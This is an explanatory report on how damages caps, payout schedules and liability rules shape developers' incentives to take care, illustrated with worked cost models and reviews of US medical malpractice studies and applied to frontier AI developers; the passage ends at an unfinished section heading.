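# Do damages caps and payout schedules weaken developers' incentives to make systems safe?

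## How liability is meant to make developers careful, and what limits on payment change

Tort law is the branch of civil law that decides when a person or company that harms someone must pay for the harm. Part of its purpose is to compensate victims. Economists and many lawyers also value it because a company that expects to pay for the accidents it causes has a financial reason to prevent them. Liability makes the company "internalize" the cost of accidents, meaning that it bears a cost that would otherwise fall on others and so takes it into account.

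In practice, many injurers never pay for all the harm they cause. Legislatures enact damages caps, which limit what an injurer must pay, either in total or for one kind of loss. Some compensation systems use a compensation schedule, which fixes the payment for each type of injury in advance. Some injurers are judgment-proof, meaning their assets and insurance are too small to pay in full what a court could award. People have long asked whether such limits lead to more accidents in medicine, manufacturing, energy and workplace safety. The question now arises for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because the worst accidents people fear from their systems would be rare and very large.

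### Kinds of damages and rules of liability

Damages are the money that an injurer owes its victim. Economic damages cover losses that have a bill or a market price, such as medical treatment, lost wages or a wrecked car. Noneconomic damages cover losses that have neither, such as pain, emotional distress and a diminished quality of life. Legislatures cap noneconomic damages most often. According to Bloomberg Law's *A Guide to Compensatory Damages*, the caps are meant to counteract the bias and sympathy that may influence juries when they set an amount that receipts can't document.

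A cap on noneconomic damages sharply reduces some awards and doesn't affect others. Under a $500,000 cap, a victim with $2 million in medical bills and lost wages and $500,000 of suffering still collects everything, while a victim with $100,000 in bills and $2 million of suffering loses $1.5 million. The legal economist Shavell (2005) observes in *Liability for Accidents* that courts tend to base damages for a death on the earnings the victim would have had, which makes the award low for young children and the elderly. When the victim had little or no income, a cap on noneconomic damages can remove most of what the injurer would have owed.

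Courts can award punitive damages on top of compensation when an injurer behaved especially badly. Shavell thinks they generally do more harm than good, with an important exception for injurers who often escape detection or a lawsuit. If a polluter that causes $1 million of harm has to pay only one time in four, an award of $4 million brings its expected liability (the payment multiplied by the chance of having to make it) back up to $1 million. American courts have limited room for this correction. According to a tort primer on Justia, the Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that punitive awards must be reasonable and proportionate to the victim's harm.

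Schwartz and Appel note in *Perspectives on the Future of Tort Damages* that the total a victim can expect from all kinds of damages often determines whether anyone sues. So a cap can lower expected liability in two ways, by shrinking the award and by making some claims not worth bringing.

Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Care means what an injurer spends, in money or effort, to make harm less likely or less severe. Negligence is the ordinary rule. Strict liability covers a few unusual dangers, such as a neighbor who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger (Weil, *Your AI Breaks It?*). Before imposing it, American courts require that an activity be highly dangerous even when people conduct it with reasonable care, and that it be uncommon (Shavell 2018).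 Shavell considers the second requirement a serious mistake because it exempts every dangerous activity that is widespread. Sellers of defective products also face a version of strict liability. Their victims must prove the defect and the injury it caused, but need not prove carelessness, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law*.

Scholars disagree about which liability rule should govern frontier AI. Negligence already applies because developers owe a general duty of reasonable care to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, as an analysis on the legal site Lawfare points out. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would have courts extend negligence gradually, for example to financial or emotional injuries from a model that behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. Weil would apply strict liability to frontier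 development, as the law does to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* summarizes another argument for strict liability, which is that AI systems are so opaque that victims will ordinarily be unable to prove negligence or a defect, and that under mainstream tort theory this difficulty justifies holding the companies that distribute them commercially strictly liable. The choice of rule matters for damages caps because the same cap can have quite different effects under negligence and strict liability.

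### The developer's choice of care

In the standard model, an injurer spends x dollars on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. An accident causes harm H, so the total cost to society is x + p(x)H, the spending on care plus the expected harm. The best level of care minimizes this sum. At that level, the last dollar spent on care prevents one dollar of expected harm.

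An injurer that is strictly liable for all of H bears this sum itself, so it chooses the best level of care on its own. Under negligence, it chooses the same level if courts set the required care there, because meeting the standard frees it from liability. Shavell's survey credits both results to Brown's 1973 work.

Now let L be the most that anyone can make the injurer pay. L may come from a statute. It may also come from the injurer's own assets, which act as a ceiling in the same way, as Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed. A strictly liable injurer then chooses x to minimize

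x + p(x) × min(H, L)

where min(H, L) is whichever of the two amounts is smaller.

Suppose a developer is about to release a system that could cause one accident, which would do $200 million of harm. If the developer spends nothing on safety, the probability of the accident is 10%. Spending $3 million lowers it to 5%, and spending $6 million lowers it to 3%. Expected harm is therefore $20 million, $10 million or $6 million. Adding the safety spending gives totals of $20 million, $13 million and $12 million, so society does best when the developer spends $6 million.

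Under strict liability, the first $3 million of care cuts the probability of having to pay by five percentage points and so saves the developer 0.05 × L, which is more than $3 million only if L is above $60 million. A further $3 million cuts the probability by two more points and saves 0.02 × L, which is more than $3 million only if L is above $150 million. The developer therefore spends nothing when L is below $60 million, $3 million when L is between $60 million and $150 million, and $6 million when L is above $150 million.

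Suppose that under negligence, courts require $6 million of care. A developer that spends this amount owes nothing after an accident, so its total cost is $6 million whatever L is. Its cost is $3 million + 0.05 × L if it spends $3 million, and 0.10 × L if it spends nothing. Both of these equal $6 million when L is $60 million and are higher when L is larger, so the developer spends the full $6 million whenever L is above $60 million. Below that, spending nothing is cheapest.

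The developer's expected total cost, care plus expected payment, comes out as follows for three values of L:

| Rule | Most the developer could owe (L) | If it spends nothing | If it spends $3m | If it spends $6m | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $200m (no cap) | $20m | $13m | $12m | $6m |
| Strict liability | $100m | $10m | $8m | $9m | $3m |
| Strict liability | $50m | $5m | $5.5m | $7.5m | Nothing |
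| Negligence | $200m (no cap) | $20m | $13m | $6m | $6m |
| Negligence | $100m | $10m | $8m | $6m | $6m |
| Negligence | $50m | $5m | $5.5m | $6m | Nothing |

A cap of $100 million halves the developer's safety spending under strict liability but has no effect on it under negligence. The last $3 million of spending lowers the probability of paying damages from 5% to 3% under strict liability, but from 5% to zero under negligence, because a careful developer owes nothing. That spending therefore remains worthwhile at a much lower cap under negligence. At a cap of $50 million, however, the developer spends nothing under either rule, and expected harm is $20 million when it could have been $6 million.

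This advantage of negligence depends on a careless developer paying for any accident it causes. Suppose courts instead charged it only for harm that proper care would have prevented. At $3 million of care the probability of an accident is 5%, but it would be 3% even with full care, so the developer expects to pay 0.02 × L. The last $3 million of care is then worth spending only if L is above $150 million, the same threshold as under strict liability. Shavell's survey acknowledges in a footnote that the sudden jump in liability disappears under this narrower definition of harm. It uses the broader definition because courts frequently lack the information to determine what proper care would have prevented. That may well be true of AI accidents, though better evidence could change it.

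To set the right standard, courts also need some idea of how p(x) falls with spending, which is hard to estimate for a new technology. If they mistakenly set the standard at $3 million, the developer will spend $3 million for any L above $30 million and will never spend more. Some care is nearly impossible to see from outside, such as how hard a safety team looks for flaws. Courts cannot include such effort in a standard, so negligence gives the developer no reason to make it. Strict liability does, because preventing accidents reduces the damages the developer pays. Under negligence, however, a developer unsure how a court will judge its conduct may spend more than the standard requires, to leave a margin.

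A cap also affects whether a developer releases a system at all. Suppose releasing the system in the example is worth $9 million to the developer. Under strict liability with no cap, release costs the developer at least $12 million, so it holds the system back, which is the right decision for society. A cap of $100 million lowers that cost to $8 million, and the developer releases the system. Under negligence, the developer releases it with or without a cap, because it spends at most $6 million on care and the victims bear the remaining risk. Shavell calls the release decision a matter of activity level, as distinct from level of care, and negligence controls activity level poorly.

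However, more activity sometimes improves safety. Rubin and Shepherd (2007) explain in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* that limits on liability could increase accidents, because injurers bear less of the cost. The limits could also reduce accidents, because lower liability costs lead to lower prices, and people then buy more medicines, safety equipment and medical care. Theory alone does not show which effect is larger.

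### Why the largest harms lose the most

A cap doesn't change what the injurer pays when the harm is below it. If the harm H is $20 million and the cap L is $100 million, the injurer pays $20 million with or without the cap. A cap removes only the harm above it from the injurer's calculation, but for very large harms that can be nearly all of the harm.

Suppose a developer faces two risks in a given year: a 5% chance of an accident that does $20 million of harm, and a 0.1% chance of one that does $5 billion. The expected harms are $1 million and $5 million. Under strict liability with a cap of $100 million, expected liability for the smaller accident stays at $1 million, but for the larger one it drops to $100,000. A safety measure that costs $1 million and halves the chance of the larger accident would prevent $2.5 million of expected harm but save the developer only $50,000. A measure that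 costs $400,000 and halves the chance of the smaller accident would still pay for itself. A developer that minimized its own costs would therefore guard against the smaller accident and neglect the larger one.

A cap can weaken the incentive to make accidents less severe, as well as less frequent. Some precautions limit the harm from an accident, for instance by letting operators shut a system down quickly. If such a precaution turns a $5 billion accident into a $500 million one, a developer with a $100 million cap pays $100 million either way and saves nothing. A cap has less effect on the incentive to take precautions that work against accidents of every size, because avoiding liability for smaller accidents still justifies some of the expense.

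Shavell's survey concludes that, in general, a cap on damages pushes the average payment below the average harm, so strictly liable injurers take too little care and engage in too much of the risky activity. A payout schedule need not have this effect, since a payment equal to the average harm can preserve the incentive even when the amount is wrong for the individual victim.

### Other reasons to be careful

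Besides liability, an accident can cost the developer lost business, damaged reputation and destroyed property of its own. If these losses total R, the developer minimizes x + p(x) × (min(H, L) + R). In the worked example under strict liability, a cap of $50 million reduced spending on care to zero. If R is $20 million, the developer has $70 million at stake and spends $3 million on care. If R is more than $100 million, it spends the full $6 million and the cap makes no difference to its care. A study that finds no effect from a cap may therefore have examined a setting where R is large, and its finding would not show that a cap has no effect where R is small.

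Customers can supply much of R when they are the ones at risk and can see the risk. In Shavell's model, buyers who know how dangerous each firm's product is compare full prices, meaning the price on the label plus the expected loss from accidents, so a careless firm loses sales even if no court ever holds it liable. If buyers know only the average risk across all firms, no single firm can charge more for being careful, and care in the model falls to zero without liability. When the victims are strangers, the full price that buyers compare doesn't include the harm. This is a problem for AI, since a company that buys access to an AI model has little reason to pay extra for protection against, say, an attack on somebody else's network.

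Safety regulations apply even if no one sues. Illinois, California and New York have all placed safety duties on large frontier developers. From January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), these developers must publish a framework for Illinois covering ten topics, including risk thresholds, review before deployment and security for model weights (the files that contain a trained model). They must also file transparency reports before deploying new models and report critical safety incidents. A developer that would skip a precaution because of a damages cap may still take it to comply with regulations. How much this helps depends on whether regulators know which precautions matter.

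Professional ethics is harder to model. Surgeons want their patients to survive whether or not they could be sued, and many engineers feel the same about the people who use what they build. Criminal law also threatens individuals with punishment for the worst conduct, which Shavell thinks can deter people with too few assets to fear damages. Several of these forces operate at once in hospitals, so a damages cap would probably matter less there than the basic model predicts.

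### How researchers look for an effect

American tort law differs from state to state, which lets researchers study damages caps by comparing states. *Medical Malpractice Liability Reform* (Cohen, 2003) is a fifty-state survey of caps on noneconomic and punitive damages, compiled for Congress. Researchers usually study caps with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that adopted a law with the change over the same years in places that did not. Black and Zabinski (2015), in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, used this method to ask whether hospital patients became less safe after states capped noneconomic damages.

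*Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example from health insurance. In 2014 a group of US states extended Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, to more adults. Between 2013 and 2014 the death rate among adults aged 20 to 64 rose by 3.7 per 100,000 in those states and by 6.3 per 100,000 in states that had still not expanded by 2019. The estimated effect is the difference, 2.6 fewer deaths per 100,000. These figures weight each county by population, so they estimate the effect on the average person. Weighting every county equally estimates the effect on the average county instead, and the two increases become 9.3 and 9.1, an effect of practically zero. The paper offers these numbers as a teaching example, not as the best estimate of Medicaid's effect.

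The method assumes what researchers call parallel trends, meaning that without the law, the two groups of places would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can observe what would have happened, and lawmakers do not adopt laws at random. If a legislature passes a cap just after an unusual surge in malpractice claims, and the surge would have faded anyway, a simple comparison will wrongly attribute the decline to the cap. People who expect a law may also change their behavior before it takes effect, which distorts the "before" measurement. A law's effects can also spill over into other states. A manufacturer that sells the same product in every state will probably make one safety decision for all of them, so a cap in one state could weaken safety everywhere and the comparison would show no effect.

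A more technical problem arises when states adopt laws in different years. If a law's effect varies across places or over time, the regression that economists used for decades can give the wrong answer, and can even make a real increase look like a decrease. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, measured how often this matters by using AI agents to re-run 1,430 estimates from 116 economics papers. Switching to newer methods changed the sign in 12.0% to 14.9% of comparisons, though part of that was noise. The older method had a 0.7% to 2.4% probability of giving a statistically significant result in the wrong direction. Older studies of damages caps therefore deserve some caution, though the choice of comparison states is probably a bigger worry than the choice of regression.

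Even a sound study of doctors or aircraft makers may provide little evidence about AI developers, depending on which payment the law limited, who paid it, what the researchers measured, and how closely the setting resembles rare, severe harm. A cap on noneconomic damages, unlike a cap on total damages, leaves the rest of the award in place. If an insurer pays the damages, a cap saves the insurer money and changes the injurer's own costs mainly through experience rating, the practice of basing premiums on the insured party's claims record. Claims can fall after a cap simply because fewer victims sue, so a count of injuries is better evidence about safety. A hospital has enough injuries each year for researchers to see a change in the rate, but an accident that a developer might cause once in a thousand years leaves no such record for researchers or for insurers setting premiums.

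## Hospital injuries after five US states capped malpractice damages

Between 2002 and 2005, nine US states capped noneconomic damages in medical malpractice cases. In five of them (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas), standard hospital safety data went back at least two years before the cap. In a 2022 study in the *Journal of Health Economics*, Black and Zabinski compared these five states with 26 others that adopted no such cap between 1999 and 2010. They concluded that hospitals became less safe after the caps.

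At least six of the 26 comparison states must already have had caps, since Moghtaderi, Farmer and Black (2017), in *Damage Caps and Defensive Medicine*, counted only 20 states with no cap at any point in nearly the same years. This shouldn't distort the result much, because difference-in-differences compares changes, and a cap that has been in force for years is unlikely to cause a sudden new change.

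### How far the caps reduced liability

The new caps ranged from $250,000 to $500,000 in four of the states and were higher in Florida, according to Needleman's *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* (2022). Like other caps on noneconomic damages, they reduced compensation most for victims with low earnings and lasting pain or disability. Critics argue that caps therefore harm women, children and the elderly most, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Damage Caps and Medical Malpractice Litigation* notes.

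Before the caps, many defendants paid less than the verdict, so jury awards overstate what they lost. Hyman, Black and Zeiler studied Texas plaintiffs who won at trial between 1988 and 2003 and received at least $25,000. Three quarters of them collected less than the jury's award plus interest.

Actual payouts are a better guide to how much liability fell. According to Needleman, Black and Zabinski estimated that payouts per physician dropped by 31% after the caps. *The Receding Tide of Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Paik, Black and Hyman, 2013) found that caps reduced both the number of paid claims and the average payout. Most of the missing claims would have led to large payouts, and stricter caps had larger effects.

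The payout for each injury probably fell by more than 31%, since the smaller total had to cover more injuries. If injuries rose by 16%, as Black and Zabinski later estimated, it fell by about 40%. *The Receding Tide of Medical Malpractice Litigation Part 1* (2013), by the same three researchers, shows that national payouts per physician were 48% lower in 2012 than in 1992, with large declines also in states that had no cap. The comparison is therefore between hospitals whose liability fell a lot and those whose liability fell less.

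### What the safety indicators count

Black and Zabinski measured safety with 22 Patient Safety Indicators, which the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a US federal agency, developed to track complications that hospitals can often prevent. When a patient goes home, hospital staff record the diagnoses and procedures as codes for billing. Each indicator is the share of stays with a particular complication, according to these codes, among all stays in which it could have occurred. One indicator covers objects left inside patients during surgery. Others cover injuries during birth and bloodstream infections from central lines, the tubes that carry drugs into a large vein.

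Hospitals enter these codes whether or not anyone sues, so a drop in lawsuits doesn't automatically lower the count. But the indicators miss a great deal of harm, such as a doctor's failure to spot a tumor six months earlier, which no billing code records. Researchers who read patients' charts find much more. *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (2023) examined a random sample of 2018 admissions at 11 Massachusetts hospitals. Nearly a quarter of the admissions involved at least one adverse event, and the reviewers judged 23% of the events preventable, according to PatientEngagementHIT's *Patient Safety Events Occur in a Quarter of Inpatient Hospitalizations*.

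The indicators also include complications that no amount of care would have prevented. If only half of the recorded events were preventable, a 16% rise in the total would require a 32% rise in preventable events.

Missing or irrelevant events do not by themselves bias the comparison. If hospitals record 30% of complications every year, a true rise of 16% still appears as a rise of 16%. But the share they record might change after a cap, which would bias the comparison.

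### The rise in injuries

Nora Freeman Engstrom reviewed a draft of the study for the legal site Jotwell in 2015 and reported an increase of 10% to 15% across a broad range of avoidable injuries. Needleman put the estimate in the 2020 version at 16%. The later figure comes from composite measures that pool the indicators. Pooling helps because each complication is rare, so a single indicator fluctuates from year to year.

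The researchers' wording became more cautious over time. In its 2014 fact sheet *New Studies Show*, the Center for Justice & Democracy, an advocacy group that opposes caps, quotes a draft from that year in which lower malpractice risk "leads to" more preventable injuries. A later fact sheet from the group quotes the 2019 draft, in which the adoption of caps "predicts" more of these injuries. The consulting firm where Zabinski works summarizes the published Black and Zabinski article more narrowly, as evidence that "certain non-fatal" events increased.

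In the 2014 draft, most of the indicators rose, including objects left inside patients, which often lead to lawsuits, and central-line infections, which seldom do. Black and Zabinski interpret this as a loss of "general deterrence", meaning that the threat of lawsuits had made hospitals more careful even about errors that patients rarely sue over. A skeptic could argue that if liability were the cause, the errors most likely to end in court should have increased the most, and that a similar rise in the others might point to something else that changed in those states. The general-deterrence reading is plausible for hospitals, where the same nurses, training and checklists prevent many kinds of error, but it would be more convincing with evidence that hospitals cut back on these things.

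Needleman applied the 16% figure to California, which capped noneconomic damages at $250,000 in 1975. The cap was still $250,000 in late 2021, when it would have been about $1.26 million if adjusted for inflation. He estimated that Medi-Cal, the state's Medicaid program, spent $1.5 billion on serious preventable events in 2018, and that a 16% reduction would save $245 million. However, undoing a 16% rise takes a reduction of only 14%, which would save about $211 million. The calculation also assumes that repealing an old cap would improve safety as much as adopting a new one had damaged it.

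### A gradual decline and no rise in deaths

Safety declined gradually after the caps. This might be because payouts also fell slowly, as Paik and colleagues found. New caps usually apply only to lawsuits filed, or injuries suffered, after a certain date, so older claims not subject to the caps were still working their way through the courts. But under either rule, the caps covered new injuries almost immediately, so a doctor who followed the law closely and adjusted to it would have become less careful at once.

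The delay fits better with slower changes inside hospitals. Black told the trade publisher Relias Media that hospitals might become less willing to invest in patient safety after a cap. A hospital that puts off training or leaves a safety post vacant may not see more injuries for a year or two. Doctors and managers may also realize only gradually that their liability risk has fallen, as they see fewer and smaller claims. Engstrom notes that earlier studies tended to look at the period right after a reform, which could explain why many of them found little effect.

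Black also suggested that doctors might attempt riskier procedures when they have less to fear from lawsuits. Injuries could then rise even if doctors were as careful as before. The best available test covers heart patients. Moghtaderi and colleagues followed about two million Medicare patients a year, aged 65 and over, and compared nine states that adopted caps, including Black and Zabinski's five, with states that had none. Catheterization, stenting and bypass surgery did not become more common after the caps and probably became slightly less common. Riskier heart procedures are therefore unlikely to explain the rise in injuries, though surgeons in other fields may have behaved differently.

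Deaths did not rise. Black told Relias Media that hospitals made more mistakes, but not fatal ones. This makes sense if doctors and nurses guard against fatal errors for reasons largely unrelated to damages, but become less careful about lesser ones. Death rates may also be too insensitive to show the effect, because most people who die in hospital die of the illness that brought them there. If preventable errors caused one hospital death in twenty and those errors became 16% more common, total deaths would rise by only 0.8%. The result rules out a large increase in deaths, but a study of five states could easily miss one that small.

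### Whether the caps caused the decline

Because only five states adopted caps, the usual formulas for statistical uncertainty can make a chance result look like a real effect. Black and Zabinski therefore used a method based on randomization inference. In the basic form of randomization inference, researchers pick five states at random, estimate the "effect" of caps as if those states had adopted them, and repeat this many times. If the imaginary caps rarely produce a change as large as the real ones did, chance is an unlikely explanation.

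This test can't rule out some other real change in the same states, and Black and Zabinski acknowledge that another change in health care or regulation could be responsible. Four of the five states are in the South, so a regional trend in hospital care might have affected most of them together. But Illinois is not in the South, and Engstrom describes the results as quite consistent across states, which counts against a purely regional cause.

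The study may also exaggerate the effect of the caps because of when states adopted them. *Are Medical Malpractice Damages Caps Constitutional* (Kelly and Mello, 2005) describes caps as typically an emergency response to a malpractice crisis. If fear of lawsuits during the crisis had made hospitals unusually careful, injuries would have been temporarily low just before the caps and would have risen again as the crisis passed, even without the caps. Liability would still affect care in that case, but the study would wrongly attribute this rise to the caps.

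Researchers can partly test the parallel-trends assumption by checking whether the two groups of states moved together before the reform. This check is fairly weak with only a few years of earlier data, but it can still reveal problems. Moghtaderi and colleagues found that heart stress tests became more common after the caps, but their use had already been rising faster in the adopting states, so the caps may not have caused the increase. The adopting states were also poorer and had fewer Medicare patients in managed care. Such differences make it more likely that the two groups would have diverged even without the caps, and a gradual rise in injuries is harder to distinguish from that divergence than a sudden jump would be.

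Two other concerns seem less serious. States often passed caps together with other limits on lawsuits, so the estimate may reflect the whole package. But Paik and colleagues found that the other limits had no significant effect on claims or payouts, which suggests that the estimate mostly reflects the cap. States also adopted their caps in different years, and Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, warn that studies in this field rarely correct for the bias this can create. But these five states adopted caps in only two years, 2003 and 2005, and the 26 comparison states adopted none, so most of the evidence comes from comparisons that avoid this bias.

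Changes in record-keeping are harder to dismiss. Engstrom writes that many experts believe the threat of lawsuits discourages doctors from disclosing their mistakes. If caps eased that fear, staff may have started to record complications they would once have left out. Recorded injuries would then have risen gradually across many indicators while deaths, which hospitals can't leave out of the records, stayed level, much like the pattern Black and Zabinski found. But hospitals have a financial reason to record complications that they bill for treating, which limits how much they would have left out before. Reviewers could test this explanation by reading full charts from before and after the caps, because it is difficult to keep a second operation to remove a forgotten sponge out of a patient's chart.

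Needleman regards the effect as real and causal. He is probably right about the direction, but the 16% figure is less certain than he suggests because recording may have improved.

### Why the size of the effect is surprising

Engstrom doubted that malpractice liability was strong enough to produce such a large change. Only about 2% of patients injured by negligence sue, and one in six valid claims receives no payment. If a negligent injury does $1 million of harm and every successful claimant collects the full amount, the average payment per injury is 0.02 × 5/6 × $1 million, or about $16,700. A 31% to 40% reduction lowers that average by roughly $5,000 to $7,000, less than 1% of the harm.

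Malpractice liability puts even less financial pressure on individual doctors, because insurers pay most of the damages. Engstrom points out that most states require doctors to carry malpractice insurance and that insurers rarely base an individual doctor's premium on past claims, so a careless doctor's premium is usually no higher than a careful one's. Doctors also have moral and professional reasons to avoid hurting patients. And if lawsuits lead doctors to hide mistakes that others could learn from, lower liability could even make hospitals safer.

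Part of the answer may be that hospitals, more than individual doctors, decide how much to spend on safety. A reduction of $5,000 to $7,000 per injury means little to one surgeon with an insurer. For a hospital that pays its own claims and has 200 negligent injuries a year, the total is more than $1 million a year, enough to affect whether it hires more nurses or infection specialists. A hospital whose insurer pays has less at stake, unless its premium reflects its own record.

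Caps may also influence doctors by changing how much liability they believe they face. Engstrom cites evidence that doctors respond more to perceived liability than to actual liability, and she therefore doubts that changing the law would change their behavior. But doctors' associations campaign for caps, and a well-publicized victory could make doctors feel much safer from lawsuits even if their actual risk fell only a little. There is little evidence on whether reforms change doctors' perceptions. Courtemanche and Garuccio found one study that tracked changes over time, in which malpractice reforms reduced the pressure doctors perceived, and another with a weaker design that found little or no relationship.

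## Births, military hospitals and the wider malpractice record

Black and Zabinski's result is unusual. Most researchers who have looked for a link between malpractice liability and the quality of care have found a weak one or none, and Courtemanche and Garuccio concluded from their 2026 review that caps on noneconomic damages do not harm patients. The findings differ partly because each team measured different things, and partly because individual doctors face little of the threat of a lawsuit.

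### Births after states changed their caps

Researchers studying obstetrics have millions of similar cases, each with a birth certificate. *First Do No Harm?* (Currie and MacLeod, 2006) used a 10% sample of US births from 1989 to 2001, about 2.4 million births, in states that changed at least one of four liability laws.

In their model, a doctor expects to pay something for an error. Lowering a damages cap reduces the payment only for errors whose harm exceeds the new cap. If 30% of errors do more than $250,000 of harm, lowering a $250,000 cap by one dollar saves the doctor an average of 30 cents per error. The doctor then takes less care, and complications rise.

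Caps could raise or lower the number of procedures. In a borderline case, the doctor chooses between a cesarean section (C-section) and a normal delivery, and lower liability makes the more error-prone option more attractive. Doctors' fees for a C-section were roughly double those for a normal delivery, so many borderline C-sections were probably unnecessary already. Currie and MacLeod therefore expected caps to lead to more of these operations.

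The results matched both predictions. With a noneconomic cap in force, C-sections were about 5% more common, and complications that doctors can sometimes prevent, such as excessive bleeding, were about 6% more common. The rate of complications that doctors cannot prevent at delivery, such as breech position, did not change, and neither did the share of babies with low scores on the Apgar test, a quick rating of a newborn's condition.

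Only eight states changed their noneconomic caps in these years, and in six of them courts struck a cap down. This helps the study, because judges ruling on a state constitution are unlikely to be reacting to events in maternity wards. C-sections declined in the 12 months before courts removed caps, which fits the incentives obstetricians faced. A new cap covers only later injuries, but when a court voids a cap, doctors lose its protection even for past injuries, so an obstetrician who expects such a ruling has a reason to adjust early.

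The result for complications is fragile, though. It appears only when Currie and MacLeod also account for other liability laws, especially limits on joint and several liability, the rule that lets a victim collect the whole award from any one defendant. When they analyzed noneconomic caps alone, the estimated change in preventable complications was practically zero. They argue that states often adopted the two reforms together and the effects offset each other, since limits on joint and several liability seemed to reduce preventable complications by 13%. That is possible, but two of the eight states both adopted and lost the two reforms on the same dates, which makes it hard to separate the effects with confidence.

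Doctors may also have recorded more complications because they operated more, since a doctor who performs a C-section usually writes down a reason for it. Among births without a C-section, the estimated increase in complications shrank from 1.6 percentage points to 0.6 and was no longer statistically significant.

Later researchers have mostly failed to repeat the finding on C-sections. Courtemanche and Garuccio list five studies that found noneconomic caps had no effect in all or part of their samples, though four of the five used the same national birth records. They also cite a 2013 study by Toshiaki Iizuka, who found more injuries to mothers and babies after caps on punitive damages but not after caps on noneconomic damages. This is odd if lower liability caused the injuries, because noneconomic caps usually reduce liability more.

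### Patients who cannot sue

A cap removes only part of a doctor's liability. US military hospitals allow a sharper test, because active-duty service members cannot sue for malpractice at all when military doctors treat them on a base. Their spouses and children can sue over treatment in the same hospitals, and any patient treated at a civilian hospital under the military's insurance can also sue.

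Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, compared the care of active-duty patients on base, where they could not sue, with their care off base, where they could. They then subtracted the same difference for patients, such as family members, who could sue in either place. If, for example, soldiers cost 8% less to treat on base than off and family members cost 3% less, the 3% would reflect differences between the two kinds of hospital, and the remaining 5% would be the estimated effect of immunity. Frakes and Gruber also studied closures of base hospitals, which sent many active-duty patients to civilian hospitals, where they could sue.

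NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that the records covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013. Both methods showed that patients who could not sue received about 5% less inpatient care. These patients also had 22% less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm to them in death rates, readmissions or other outcomes.

Defensive medicine means tests and procedures that doctors order mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. If the missing 5% was defensive, patients lost little. Some may have gained, since procedures carry risks. A C-section, for example, can lead to an infection or make it harder for a woman to have more children. A drop in treatment after a cap is therefore weak evidence that doctors have become careless.

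Lower liability can also lead to more treatment. A second study of the military system, Frakes and Gruber's *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices* (2020), found that doctors performed more C-sections when they were immune from lawsuits, again with no measurable harm to patients. MIT News put the increase at about 4%. Gruber's explanation is that doctors who worry about harm from something they did, rather than something they failed to do, may protect themselves by treating less. The increase is close to Currie and MacLeod's 5%, and newborns seemed to do no worse in either study.

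Liability can evidently fall to zero for some patients without obvious harm to them. But soldiers and their families share the same wards, nurses and checklists. If immunity led a base hospital to spend less on safety in general, both groups would suffer, and the difference between them would stay the same. Comparing the two groups can therefore detect changes in decisions that doctors make for one patient at a time, such as whether to order a scan, but it would largely miss a hospital-wide decline of the kind that Black and Zabinski suspect.

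Active-duty patients are also healthier than most people. Only about 0.5% of the hospital patients in the military records died within 90 days, so a small change in the death rate would be hard to see. Frakes and Gruber do not regard their results on outcomes as conclusive. More treatment can accompany better outcomes. In *Public and Private Options in Practice*, Frakes, Gruber and Justicz (2023) found that births in civilian hospitals used slightly more resources than births on base and had notably better outcomes.

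### A cap compared with a higher standard of care

Under a negligence rule, a moderate cap on damages does not necessarily reduce care, because an injurer who meets the legal standard owes nothing. This applies to doctors too, except that they largely set the standard themselves, since courts judge a doctor mainly by what other doctors customarily do.

Frakes and Jena (2014), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, argue that a cap should matter little when the law judges doctors by customary practice. A doctor who follows custom risks liability only if a court misjudges what is customary. Fear of that mistake may push the doctor to do somewhat more than custom requires, and a cap weakens that fear without changing what the law requires.

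They tested this with a national survey of hospital records from 1979 to 2005, during which 25 states adopted or lost caps on noneconomic damages. They measured hospital deaths from conditions such as heart attacks and strokes, hospital stays that good outpatient care would have prevented, and injuries and complications in childbirth. Each measure changed by about 2% or less after a cap, and none of the changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. The 95% confidence intervals excluded increases larger than 4.3% to 6.9%, depending on the measure. Cancer screening rates, which came from a separate survey, also hardly changed.

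The interval for birth complications is consistent with Currie and MacLeod's 6% increase, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. These narrow ranges also come from Frakes and Jena's simplest calculations. When they added controls and let each state follow its own trend, the estimate for delivery complications moved from a 1.2% decrease to a 4.2% increase, and they could no longer rule out a 15% increase in injuries to mothers. The survey averaged about 600 deliveries per state each year, with roughly two dozen such injuries, so a moderate change would be hard to detect.

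Frakes and Jena also examined states that changed the standard of care. Courts once judged doctors against others in the same locality. Beginning in the 1960s, most states replaced this rule with a national standard, about 14 of them during the study period. In states where care had been worse than the national average, the new rule required doctors to improve. With the full set of controls, hospital deaths in these states fell by 9%, avoidable hospital stays by 22% and delivery complications by 42%.

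In states where care had been better than average, doctors mostly did not do worse, even though the national standard allowed it. Delivery complications did rise by 11% and hospital deaths by 5%, though most of the increase in deaths came before the law changed. The other measures barely worsened or improved.

Few patients sue, so a 42% drop is hard to believe as a response to lawsuits. States that start with unusually bad figures also tend to improve, partly because a bad figure from a small sample is often bad luck. Frakes and Jena checked the years before each change and saw no sign that these states were already catching up, which makes coincidence less likely. They suggest that doctors may have learned from the new standard what better care looked like, and that fear of liability may have played only a small part. If so, a later cap would not undo the improvement.

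The contrast between the two reforms is informative even if the numbers are too large. If courts judged AI developers by their industry's customs, developers would in effect set their own standard, and removing a damages cap would do little to raise it.

### How the reviews counted the evidence

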